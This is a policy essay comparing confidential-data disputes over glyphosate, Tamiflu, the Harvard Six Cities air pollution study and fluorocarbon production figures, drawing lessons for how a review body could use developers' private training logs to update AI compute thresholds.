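In August 2026, California's register of official reports showed nothing filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law does not require the department to publish a draft or hold a formal comment period. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a remedy for "scope creep", in which cheaper computing brings more companies under the law. Both scope creep and the instruction that the department keep the definition at the frontier of AI development would be reasons to raise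 the threshold.

### The arguments for secrecy and disclosure

Developers have a strong case for keeping training logs secret, since a rival could use one to skip months of expensive experiments. Trade secrets also keep their legal protection only if they stay secret. Companies can add that they will give fuller answers to regulators they trust not to leak.

The case for confidentiality is weaker for the total compute of a finished run. The chip counts and running times behind it are less sensitive than a model's design, and several developers have published totals without obvious harm. Competitors can still learn something about a company's budget and methods from a total, especially if they already know how well the model performs. Publishing a range, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would limit what they learn and still be far more precise than many outside estimates.

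Civil society groups that want disclosure can point out that a threshold determines which models get extra scrutiny, and that the public bears the risk if the threshold is wrong. Outsiders cannot check confidential figures for errors. Companies may also label too much of their information secret. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) names trade-secrecy claims as a difficulty in enforcing the AI Act.

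Under its rules on fines, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted copy and describe what it removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as public. It can also disclose a genuine secret when there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. Applying these rules to threshold reviews would leave most logs confidential but stop a developer from withholding whole documents because of a few sensitive lines. EU law already goes further for pesticides, where the authorities publish most of the safety studies that companies submit.

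## Glyphosate and Tamiflu: unpublished company studies in health reviews

The EU began publishing pesticide studies after a long dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 a body that used only public evidence called glyphosate a probable cause of cancer, but within 14 months two other bodies that had also read unpublished company studies called it an unlikely cause. A few years earlier, researchers reviewing the influenza drug Tamiflu had found that most of the trials supporting an important claim for the drug had never been published in a journal.

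A body reviewing AI compute thresholds could use only published work, or it could trust experts who have seen confidential company data. The glyphosate and Tamiflu disputes show weaknesses in both policies.

### Three reviews of one weedkiller

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, published its full review of glyphosate in *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017). Its working group placed glyphosate in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans", the agency's second-highest category. The group found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that glyphosate can harm cells in two ways that known carcinogens do. It used only publicly available evidence so that other scientists could check it. IARC says it considered about 1,000 publications and other sources.

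The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) finished its own review that November. Companies that want the EU to renew its approval of a pesticide ingredient submit a dossier of studies. One member state, in this case Germany, drafts an assessment, and EFSA reviews the draft with experts from the other national authorities. The reviewers had the companies' original studies as well as the published ones. EFSA's announcement, *Glyphosate*, calls the substance "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard". All but one of the national experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal studies showed that it causes cancer.

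The third review came from the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, a group of experts who advise on pesticides in food. It took IARC's classification into account, according to WHO (2016), and concluded in May 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people "exposed via the diet". The joint meeting also depends on company files, and its report, FAO/WHO's *Pesticide residues in food 2015* (2015), warns that most of its evaluations rest on unpublished proprietary data.

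| Review | Evidence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, March 2015 | Public sources only | Can glyphosate, alone or in weedkillers, cause cancer in some circumstances? | Probably |
| EFSA, November 2015 | Company studies and published studies | Can glyphosate alone cause cancer? | Unlikely |
| FAO/WHO, May 2016 | Company studies and published studies | Do people risk cancer from glyphosate in food? | Unlikely |

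### Different questions or different evidence

The reviewers in the table were answering different questions, so some of their disagreement would have remained even if they had all had the same access to the unpublished studies.

A cancer hazard is something that can cause cancer in some circumstances, and a cancer risk is the harm to expect from a given exposure to it. IARC looks for hazards "even when risks are very low at current exposure levels", in a passage that Bayer, which now owns Roundup, quotes in its own defence. A substance could be dangerous to someone who sprays it every working day and harmless in the amounts found in bread. This is why the WHO could describe the findings of IARC and the joint meeting as "different, yet complementary" (The Western Producer, *Glyphosate unlikely cancer causing, says UN expert*), and that description seems fair for those two bodies.

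EFSA's finding, like IARC's, was about hazard, so the distinction does not explain why they disagreed. In a reply to critics, EFSA cited official guidance that the EU's criteria for classifying carcinogens are strongly linked to IARC's. EFSA's main explanation, given in its fact sheet *Glyphosate* (2015), was that IARC considered whole weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while the EU assessed only the pure substance and left each product to national authorities. Weedkillers contain other chemicals, some of which help glyphosate penetrate plants. EFSA thought these other chemicals probably explained why some products damaged DNA in tests when glyphosate alone did not.

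EFSA had key company studies that IARC had not considered. The first EU draft lacked several studies of human populations that IARC had used, but the EU added them later. The two bodies also interpreted the animal studies differently. EU reviewers found no significant increase in tumours in any of nine long-term rat studies, whereas IARC found significant effects in two rat studies. IARC also found upward trends in two mouse studies, but the EU reviewers judged these trends insignificant. EFSA was wary of relying on tumours that appeared only at high doses, because a dose high enough to cause general poisoning can produce tumours that a lower dose would not.

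The results of the unpublished studies were also mixed. The EU dossier apparently held three mouse studies and two rat studies that IARC could not use, and two of the mouse studies reported a significant trend in kidney tumours. With access to these studies, an IARC group might have become more confident in its classification. A company's private files can contain evidence against it, and outsiders who assume otherwise may stop asking for them.

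The published-only rule excluded relevant evidence even where no company was involved. Chemistry World covered a Reuters investigation into unpublished data, favourable to glyphosate, from a large, publicly funded study of American farmers and other pesticide users. Aaron Blair, who chaired the IARC group, had worked on that study and knew the results, but the rule barred the group from considering them. The results appeared in a journal more than two years after the Lyon meeting and showed no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the type of cancer at issue. Monsanto, which then made Roundup, and an American chemical industry group suggested that IARC withdraw its report. IARC (2018) complained of "unprecedented, coordinated efforts to undermine the evaluation", which it attributed largely to the agrochemical industry.

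### Benbrook's count of the genotoxicity tests

Company and published evidence differ most sharply on genotoxicity, or damage to DNA. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compares the tests that IARC relied on with those used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. Benbrook counted individual tests, or assays, and one study can report several. One of the 95 company assays was positive, compared with 89 of the 122 published assays.

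However, companies and academics had run different kinds of tests. The table groups Benbrook's counts by type and includes tests of pure glyphosate, weedkillers and the main chemical glyphosate breaks down into.

| Type of test | Company assays positive | Published assays positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Chromosome damage in live mammals (micronucleus test) | 1 of 29 | 10 of 20 |
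| Direct DNA damage | 0 of 2 | 59 of 68 |
| All other types | 0 of 13 | 19 of 27 |
| Total | 1 of 95 | 89 of 122 |

More than half of the company assays used a cheap bacterial test that almost never gives a positive result for glyphosate. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. More than half of the published assays looked for direct DNA damage, which companies rarely tested for. The choice of test explains much of the gap between company and published results, but not all of it. In the micronucleus test, which both used often, 3% of company results and half of published results were positive.

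Benbrook suggests that one reason is that researchers in company studies sometimes see an effect but still classify the test as negative, for example because the dose was excessive or the chemical reached the animal by a route that is not relevant to people. Those judgements may be sound, but readers cannot assess them without the full study.

Publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, could have the opposite effect. An academic who finds that glyphosate does nothing to cells in a dish has little to write about, so the published results may exaggerate the share of positive tests. Benbrook notes that nobody knows how many tests, by companies or academics, went unreported. He has testified as an expert for people suing Monsanto, but his counts are still useful because he took them from IARC and EPA tables and published his spreadsheets.

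Benbrook attributes the disagreement between IARC and the EPA over glyphosate to differences in both the evidence they used and the questions they asked. The EPA relied mostly on company studies, assessed mainly pure glyphosate, and considered the public's exposure through food, while IARC also considered people who spray weedkiller for a living. The EPA cited 51 of the 118 assays in IARC's main tables, and it gave little weight to the 24 of those that tested weedkillers rather than pure glyphosate. The comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement would disappear if both bodies read the same studies, because no single panel has answered both questions using both sets of evidence.

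### The court rulings and the 2019 disclosure law

For years, critics of EFSA's conclusion could not read the company studies behind it. Anthony Tweedale, a chemicals campaigner, asked EFSA for two studies it had used to set a safe daily intake. Four members of the European Parliament asked for the methods and results of the cancer studies. EFSA refused both requests, mainly to protect the companies' commercial interests.

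On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court overturned both refusals. EU law presumes that the public interest in disclosure outweighs commercial interests when a document contains information about emissions into the environment. Farmers release glyphosate into the environment on purpose, and the court held that the public is entitled to know the effects of such a release as well as its amount. The presumption would probably not cover a developer's training log, since a training method is not an emission.

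Three months later the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. The regulation was partly a response to a petition against glyphosate that more than a million Europeans had signed. EFSA must now publish the studies companies submit with an application early in its assessment, and anyone can comment on them. A company may keep certain details secret, such as its manufacturing process, only if it shows that disclosure would significantly harm it.

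The regulation also makes it harder for companies to withhold studies. Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA before starting any study meant to support an application. EFSA can then compare the dossier with the list of notified studies, and a company that omits one without a good reason risks having its application rejected or delayed. In exceptional cases of serious controversy, the European Commission can order new studies to check the old ones.

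Publishing a study does not give competitors the right to use it. The FAO/WHO report says national authorities should not approve a pesticide based on its evaluations unless the owner of the data has agreed or has supplied the data. A company's cancer study therefore keeps much of its commercial value after publication, because a rival that has read it may still have to pay to use it or repeat it to get its own product approved.

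### A published paper without independent authors

In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. All three worked outside Monsanto. The paper became one of the most cited on glyphosate, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). In 2017 a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee proposed saving money on a new paper "by us doing the writing" and having outside scientists edit it and sign their names. The employee recalled that the company had handled the 2000 paper that way.

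The journal took no action on the paper for eight years. In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had studied the paper's influence, asked for its retraction, and the notice appeared that November. The editor, Martin van den Berg, said he had received no earlier complaint. He cited "serious ethical concerns regarding the independence and accountability of the authors" (quoted in The New Lede, *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). He also criticised the paper for basing its conclusion about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. The EPA has said that its new assessment will not rely on the paper.

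Bayer replies that the paper's acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's contribution. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, an editorial by Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, calls for the journal to reverse the retraction. The 66 signatories, ten of whom disclose work or legal involvement connected with glyphosate, object that the editor found no scientific error. They add that Williams's medical college looked into the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no support for it. They also say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that Monsanto could show the paper's authors only its own.

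That last point is another reason for a threshold review body to seek records from more than one developer. But Borgert and colleagues make too little of who wrote the paper. Readers allow for a company's interest when they know that the company wrote the text, and thanking its staff for "scientific support" does not disclose this. The paper was published and peer reviewed, so a rule that admitted only published work would have accepted it, even though readers could not inspect the Monsanto studies on which it depended.

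Borgert and colleagues also argue that regulators with access to all the studies later reached similar conclusions. This is evidence that the 2000 paper was not badly wrong, but weaker evidence that it was right, because, as Benbrook observes, regulators around the world mostly cite the same company studies. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement among the same number of separate investigations.

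Whether glyphosate causes cancer remains in dispute. In November 2026 the US National Institutes of Health issued reviews that linked glyphosate weedkillers to blood cancers in people and glyphosate itself to several types of tumour in animals, according to Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026). Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, answered that the documents contained no new data and that the existing data did not support much of a link. The EPA has not finished its own review. *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate* (Martin, 2026) describes an agreement under which the EPA is now sharing research with the US health department but will make the decision alone.

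### How reviewers obtained the Tamiflu trials

Regulators had the company studies when they assessed glyphosate, but independent reviewers of Tamiflu started with a published paper and only later learned that they had seen little of the evidence behind it.

Tamiflu is Roche's brand name for oseltamivir. Governments stockpiled it in case of an influenza pandemic, and the UK alone spent £424 million. They hoped it would prevent pneumonia and hospital admissions as well as shorten the illness. Much of the support for this hope came from a 2003 paper by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, who pooled ten Roche trials and reported fewer complications and hospital admissions.

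Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on that paper in its 2006 review of influenza drugs. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, wrote to Cochrane that only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals. The Cochrane reviewers could not check the other eight. Roche offered them data if they signed a confidentiality agreement and kept its existence secret, but they did not sign. When they updated their review that December, they left out the eight trials and no longer endorsed the claim about complications.

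The reviewers wanted the full clinical study reports. A journal article about a trial takes up perhaps ten pages, while the clinical study report, which the company writes for regulators, can run to thousands. It typically includes the trial's original plan and every later change, the statistical plan, and tables for outcomes left out of the article. Roche first sent only parts of the reports. The European Medicines Agency released about 25,000 more pages under freedom of information rules, but its set was also incomplete. After a public campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*, Roche handed over the remaining reports in 2013, four years after Hayashi's letter. It removed some details to protect patients and staff.

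Tom Jefferson and colleagues at Cochrane published the resulting review in April 2014. They had obtained 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. Their main analysis covered 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants and 26 Relenza trials with 14,628. In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time until symptoms first eased by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It did not significantly reduce hospital admissions. Nausea and vomiting were each about 4 percentage points more common in adults who took it.

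The reports mattered most for pneumonia. Patients who took Tamiflu seemed to get it less often, but the full reports contained details that readers could not have found in the 2003 paper. The trials had no common definition of pneumonia and mostly counted unconfirmed cases, and the benefit was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

### The reply in the Lancet

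In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues published in the *Lancet* what was in effect a reply to the Cochrane team. They analysed nine trials in 4,328 adults, using individual patient records that Roche supplied and the Cochrane team lacked. A foundation with a grant from Roche paid for the work.

| Effect of Tamiflu in adults | Cochrane, 2014 | Lancet, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms end sooner, all patients | 16.8 hours | 17.8 hours |
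| Symptoms end sooner, patients with confirmed influenza | Not a main result | 25.2 hours |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference | 0.6% with the drug, 1.7% without (confirmed influenza) |
| Extra patients with nausea | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Extra patients who vomited | 4.6% | 4.7% |

The two teams nearly agree on the questions they both asked, even though one had a company's support and the other had fought that company for years. They disagree about which patients to count. Dobson and colleagues concentrated on people whose tests confirmed influenza, since the drug cannot help anyone else. The Cochrane team preferred to count everyone treated, because a doctor who prescribes Tamiflu seldom knows for certain who has influenza. The team also suspected that the drug reduces the antibodies that some of the tests measure, which would mean the confirmed patients in the two groups were not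 comparable.

Hospital admissions were so rare in these trials that a few cases could change the result. A 2023 analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* pooled 15 trials in more than 6,000 patients with confirmed influenza and found no clear reduction in admissions. This finding favours the Cochrane view, although the margin of error allows for a modest benefit.

Access to the full data narrowed the argument about Tamiflu to a few points that other people could examine, but did not end it. Before 2009, doctors could read a confident claim in a journal but had no way to test it. Developers' logs could narrow the argument over the efficiency multiplier in the same way, though reviewers would still have to choose between the frontier rate and the catch-up rate.

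### What carries over to compute data

Publication bias would make a threshold too low. Suppose a developer compares ten new training methods with the old ones. Two cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 and the other eight by a factor of 2. If the developer publishes only the two best results, a reviewer would use a multiplier of 6 and lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^24 after a year. The mean of all ten is 2.8, which would give a threshold of 3.6 × 10^24. Using only published results would therefore set the threshold about half as high as the full record supports and bring smaller developers under the rule without good reason.

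A register like EFSA's is the best remedy in either case. A developer could notify a review body of each large comparison before starting it, giving the amount of compute and general purpose but not the method. The body would then know how many results to ask for. Small experiments are too numerous to register, and a developer could disguise a comparison as an ordinary run, so the register would cover only the largest tests, which are the ones missing from the public record.

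A review body should also commit to a method before it sees the files. The American scientists who reviewed the animal studies of glyphosate sent their plan for peer review in January 2026 and revised it in March, eight months before their results came out (Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues, 2026, *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*). If a body publishes in advance which baseline it will use and which runs it will count, critics can't easily accuse it of picking the ones that suit it.

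The second policy, trusting experts who have seen the private files, needs a safeguard against counting the same evidence more than once. If three national regulators read the same two developers' logs and all arrive at a multiplier of 5, outsiders should count their agreement as one finding. Each regulator should say which companies' records it used.

A body reviewing AI compute thresholds would lack some of the health regulators' advantages. A drug or pesticide company needs permission to sell its product, and a regulator can withhold permission until the company hands over its studies. Most AI developers need no such approval, so the review body would have less leverage. It would also have less time. The Cochrane reviewers waited four years for their reports, and a threshold left unrevised for that long would be far out of date.

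The most important difference between these cases and AI training methods is what a reader can do with the published document. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports behind new medicines after it has decided on them. By then the company has its approval and usually has patents, so it can sell the drug for years even though rivals can read about its side effects. A training method may stay valuable for as long as it works better than the alternatives, and a rival who reads about it can start using it the same week, undetected. Publication would also change the quantity under review. Publishing a study of glyphosate does not change how toxic the chemical is, but publishing a better training method makes other developers more efficient and leaves the threshold further out of date.

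The four members of the European Parliament asked for the methods and results of the cancer studies. A toxicology laboratory can usually disclose both with little harm to its business, because its methods follow standard guidelines that any competitor can look up. An AI developer comparing training methods would need to keep the methods secret, but it could probably still publish some other details after a delay, such as the compute used, the tests used and the size of the gain. Readers would learn that somebody had become four times as efficient but not how, so they could not repeat the experiment. A custodian would have to reanalyse the records in private to check the claim.

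## Air pollution: independent reanalysis of private data

In the late 1990s, during a dispute over US air pollution rules, a Massachusetts research body called the Health Effects Institute reanalysed a contested study of pollution and deaths. It acted as custodian of the private health records behind the study and did not release them. Its team confirmed the main finding and published a long report on its methods. The case shows that private reanalysis can work well but may not satisfy politicians, who were still arguing about the records twenty years later.

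### The Harvard Six Cities study

*An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), by Dockery, Pope and colleagues, reported the results of the Harvard Six Cities study. Critics had faulted earlier comparisons of cities for not directly controlling for smoking. From the mid-1970s the Harvard researchers therefore enrolled 8,111 adults in six north-eastern and midwestern cities, asked about their smoking, education, weight and work, and followed them for 14 to 16 years to see who died. They also measured the air in each city, including fine particles (less than 2.5 micrometres across).

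The researchers used a Cox proportional-hazards model, in which each characteristic multiplies a person's risk of dying at any given time:

death rate = baseline rate × e^(b × pollution + c × smoking + …)

The baseline depends on age and sex, and the researchers estimate b, c and the other constants from the deaths. After these adjustments, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The most polluted city had 18.6 more micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, so each extra microgram was associated with a death rate about 1.25% higher.

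In 1997 the EPA relied partly on this study to set new national standards for fine particles. It also used a larger American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults, which had found a 17% difference between cities. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted the original data. Some argued that the public was entitled to any federally funded data. But the participants had given their health information under promises of confidentiality, and the Harvard researchers would not release it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

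### Choosing the team and agreeing on access

In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it the original data. The American Cancer Society later did the same. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the arrangements in detail.

The institute typically got half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold motor vehicles and engines, so the regulator and an industry it regulated paid for the same work. Neither could choose the analysts. The EPA also paid part of this project's cost.

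The institute first appointed a nine-member expert panel to oversee the work. It ruled out anyone who had worked on either study but did not automatically reject people who had taken a public position on the new standards. One member, Suresh Moolgavkar, had co-written a critical review of the evidence on particles the year before. A separate advisory board included people from General Motors, Mobil, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association.

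Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the reanalysis. The panel judged their experience and independence, then looked for conflicts of interest, such as advocacy research on the particle standards, close collaboration with the original researchers or a role in writing the EPA's review of the science. It chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

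All the parties signed an access agreement in March 1998. Krewski's team received the original data but had to keep them in a dedicated secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies at the end. Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership of their data, and nobody else could see them without the original researchers' written consent. The team owned its new analyses. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they did not take part in the reanalysis.

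Critics who could not see the records still had some influence on the team's analysis. They had suggested, for example, that the original researchers had not allowed properly for smoking or lack of exercise. The institute held a workshop for 75 people to identify such questions, and presented the team's plan for public comment in April 1998. In a compute review, a developer's rivals could similarly propose tests for a custodian to run on logs that the rivals would never see.

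### The audit and the alternative models

The team's auditors first compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study with the computer files. In the Harvard sample, one questionnaire and two certificates were missing, and the auditors found few errors in the rest.

The most important error was in a computer program, which had stopped counting some participants too early and lost about 1% of the follow-up time. The losses were greatest in two of the cleaner cities. Restoring this time generally raised the estimated effect of pollution. In the Cancer Society's data, programming errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Releasing an anonymous data file might not have exposed such errors, because a reader could not have traced each entry to a questionnaire or a death certificate.

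Even with full access, the auditors could not check everything. Harvard's original database of air measurements no longer existed, so they worked from a reconstruction. The Cancer Society study had used pollution data collected by others, which nobody could audit. The auditors built a replacement from government monitoring records and found a 14% difference in death rates, compared with 18% using the original measurements in the same 50 cities.

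Next, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues repeated the original calculation and got a 28% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted of the six cities, instead of 26%. They then varied the model. The table gives this difference with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Adjusts for | Higher death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Age and sex only | 33% (14% to 54%) |
| Original | The factors in the 1993 paper | 29% (11% to 50%) |
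| Full | Many more factors, including alcohol, marital status and details of smoking | 27% (9% to 49%) |
| Extended | Only those factors from the full model that improved its fit | 28% (9% to 49%) |

Other tests gave less support to the original findings. When the team let pollution levels vary over the years instead of using a long-term average, the estimate fell from 32% to 16%, though it remained statistically significant. The effect was large among people with at most a high school education but disappeared among those with more education. In the Cancer Society data, adjusting for sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, cut the effect of sulphate particles from 16% to 4%.

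Krewski and colleagues concluded that the link between pollution and death was real but that more than one pollutant might be responsible. A separate panel reviewed their work and agreed. The panel also thought the Harvard study had too few data points to justify its regression, because its thousands of participants came from only six cities. More access to the study's data could not fix this. A custodian with thousands of training logs from five developers would have a similar problem if it tried to explain why some developers are more efficient than others.

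### The dispute over private data

The institute published its report in July 2000, but opponents of the particle standards kept attacking the studies as "secret science". Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science*, for example, used details from the reanalysis to question the quality of the Cancer Society's data, which volunteers had collected. Moolgavkar also remained unconvinced. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule 2012) cites two papers he wrote after serving on the expert panel, in which he questioned the statistical models and the evidence at low levels of pollution.

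In 2018, under President Trump, the EPA proposed to require public data for the key studies behind its major regulations. The milder final rule, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), took effect on 6 January 2021. The agency would still consider every relevant study, but among the "pivotal" studies, which determined how strict a regulation should be, it would give "greater consideration" to those whose data on doses and effects outside experts could reanalyse.

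The rule allowed restricted access to the data, for instance through a secure facility or a confidentiality agreement, instead of public release. The EPA's head could also exempt a study from the rule if a third party had already validated its data through reanalysis. The Six Cities study might well have qualified, although a political appointee would have made the decision.

The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA had issued it under its power to manage its own internal affairs, but a federal judge in Montana ruled in late January that it went beyond internal procedure. President Biden's EPA then asked the judge to strike it down, according to E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule*. The environmental groups that had sued did not object, and the judge granted the request on 1 February. The order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Environmental Defense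 Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), concerns only the EPA's legal authority, and the court did not decide whether a regulator should give less weight to private data.

Trump returned to the subject in his second term with an executive order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (23 May 2025). It tells federal agencies to favour research that is reproducible and transparent, and to publish the data behind influential scientific findings. According to *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*, a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the duty to publish covers only data in an agency's possession, with exceptions for sensitive personal information and confidential business information. It probably wouldn't cover Harvard's health records or most of a developer's training log.

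The order has not restored the 2021 rule. As of 2026, the EPA still lists it as vacated on its website. Federal agencies therefore have a general instruction to make science reproducible, but the EPA no longer has its specific test for weighing studies with private data.

### Whether private data should count for less

Supporters of the 2021 rule had a good argument that the public has to take a study's result on trust if no outsider can reanalyse its data. The EPA cited evidence that journals' data policies do not solve this problem. In one survey, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 computational papers in *Science* and obtained them for only 44%, although the journal required authors to share them. The National Association of Scholars' *Comments on EPA's Final Rule, "Strengthening Transparency"* adds that, without such a rule, the experts who weigh the evidence can make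 arbitrary judgements. Naming the pivotal studies would at least let critics know which ones to examine.

Opponents replied that the availability of a study's data is a poor guide to its quality. Long-term health research also depends on participants trusting researchers to keep their records private, so the rule would have counted against some of the best evidence on pollution. It would also have counted against older studies whose data no longer exist. Democratic members of Congress called it a rule "to censor science" in the title of a statement from Rep. Suzanne Bonamici's office, *Committee Members Celebrate Vacating of EPA Rule to Censor Science* (2021). The EPA denied that the rule would favour industry, saying that it applied regardless of what a study had found.

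The opponents have the better case when independent researchers have already reanalysed the data. This had happened with the Six Cities study by 2000, so there was little reason after that to discount it because its records were private. The supporters' complaint is much harder to answer when nobody outside has checked a study.

Compute thresholds raise a further objection to discounting private data. University researchers held the pollution records, and the industry that wanted weaker rules was demanding their release. In AI, the regulated companies hold the records. If a review body gave less weight to private evidence, a developer that had found a much more efficient training method could reduce the method's effect on the threshold by keeping the evidence private. It would be better to give a developer's figures little weight until a custodian has reanalysed them, and full weight afterwards.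 The body would also need the power to demand the records.

### What a compute review could copy

The main parts of the institute's method were funding from both sides of the dispute, a team with no ties to the original researchers, full access to the records, and a published report with all the methods and results. Together these can replace public release of the data for readers who want to know whether a finding holds up under competent criticism, such as legislators and judges, who rarely want to rerun the statistics. The method is not enough for someone who distrusts the custodian or wants to test their own idea on the data years later.

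The funding would be harder to balance in AI. If the 28 companies paid equal shares, each supplied less than 2% of the Health Effects Institute's budget. If five frontier developers paid half of a custodian's costs in equal shares, each would supply 10%, and the custodian would be more vulnerable to losing one of them. Fixed fees set by law would be safer than voluntary contributions.

The access agreement would suit developers fairly well, particularly the duty to return or destroy copies. It should also require developers to keep the originals, since the Cancer Society destroyed its paper questionnaires after microfilming them and then lost other records in an office move.

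Krewski's team could test a new statistical model by running another calculation on the same data. A custodian could do some of this with training logs, for example by recalculating the efficiency multiplier with a different baseline or with a teacher model's compute included. But it would have to pay for any comparison training run that the developer had never done.

The time a reanalysis takes is a more serious obstacle. The table shows how far a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should have fallen by each stage of a reanalysis as long as the institute's, given a multiplier of 3.

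| Stage | Date | Months since the request | Threshold should now be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard asks for a reanalysis | April 1997 | 0 | 10^25 |
| The institute approves the team | November 1997 | 7 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| The parties sign the access agreement | March 1998 | 11 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| The institute publishes the report | July 2000 | 39 | 2.8 × 10^23 |

By the end, the old threshold would be about 36 times too high. A permanent custodian with a team and standard agreements already in place could save most of the first 11 months. It could also publish the audit and the repeated calculation first, and the alternative models later. In 1997 the EPA set its standards on the evidence it had, without waiting for the reanalysis, and the institute timed its work to inform the next review. A threshold body could likewise change the threshold provisionally and correct it when the custodian reports.

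Finding analysts for AI developers' data may be harder still. Many universities employ epidemiologists, so the institute had 13 teams to choose from and could exclude anyone close to the original researchers and still find a good group. Far fewer people understand frontier training runs, and most of them have worked for a developer. An engineer who used to work for one company is not independent when reading that company's logs, and may be a security risk when reading a rival's. The air pollution reanalysis did not carry that security risk, because participants' smoking histories were of no use to a competitor.

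A custodian could get by with fewer such people if it divided the work, as the institute did when it hired specialist auditors. Accountants and data centre engineers could verify how many chips a run used and for how long, and statisticians from outside the industry could calculate the multiplier. Only judging whether a comparison between two training methods was fair would require frontier experience. A custodian might need just a handful of people for this, on long contracts that barred them from returning to a developer for some years. They would be expensive, and each developer would probably want a veto over who read its logs. The custodian should allow objections for a stated conflict of interest but make the final choice itself, since a developer with a veto could keep out the people most likely to find a mistake.

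## Fluorocarbon figures: pooled company data and confidential inventories

The reanalysis of the air pollution studies took more than three years. A much simpler method is for a custodian to add up the secret figures and publish the total. The makers of fluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, used this method from 1976 into the 2000s. Each company sent its production and sales figures to an accountant, who published the totals. Scientists used these totals to estimate how much gas was reaching the atmosphere.

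Governments have a similar problem when they report greenhouse gas emissions, because a single factory's emissions can reveal how much its owner produces. They may publish a combined figure and let a few foreign experts see the numbers behind it.

### Twenty companies and one accountant

By the mid-1970s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were damaging the ozone layer, and they needed to know how much the world was making. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) shows how the industry's survey worked in its early years. Producers sent questionnaires directly to an accounting firm, Alexander Grant, which added up the answers from 20 companies and their subsidiaries, including DuPont, Hoechst, Imperial Chemical Industries and Daikin. The firm published the companies' names, yearly production of the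 two main gases back to 1931, and sales by use. The only geographic breakdown was by hemisphere, with the northern hemisphere accounting for about 95% of sales.

The accountants stated that they had made "no attempt to independently verify" the answers. The companies estimated their own probable errors, and the firm combined these into a margin of about 1.2% for all the CFC-11 ever made. The firm's formula assumes that the errors are unrelated. If the companies had all understated their output for the same reason, the true error could have been much larger.

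A custodian of compute figures should do more than this. In a sample report from EPA (2025) on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which have replaced many CFCs, the auditor obtains the company's internal records, compares them with the balance that the regulator holds and reports any discrepancy. The company in the sample had exceeded one of its allowances.

The 1982 survey also had to estimate non-participants' production. The Soviet Union had published figures for 1968 to 1975 showing production growing 18% a year, and the survey assumed that this growth had continued. It put Eastern Europe at 15% of the Soviet total and China at zero. On these assumptions, the 20 companies made about 93% of the world's CFC-11 in 1981 but only 78% of its CFC-12. Most of the remaining CFC-12 production was therefore extrapolated from Soviet data that ended six years earlier. Pooled data from American AI developers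 would have the same gap if Chinese companies stayed out, and a custodian would have to fill it with estimates like Epoch AI's.

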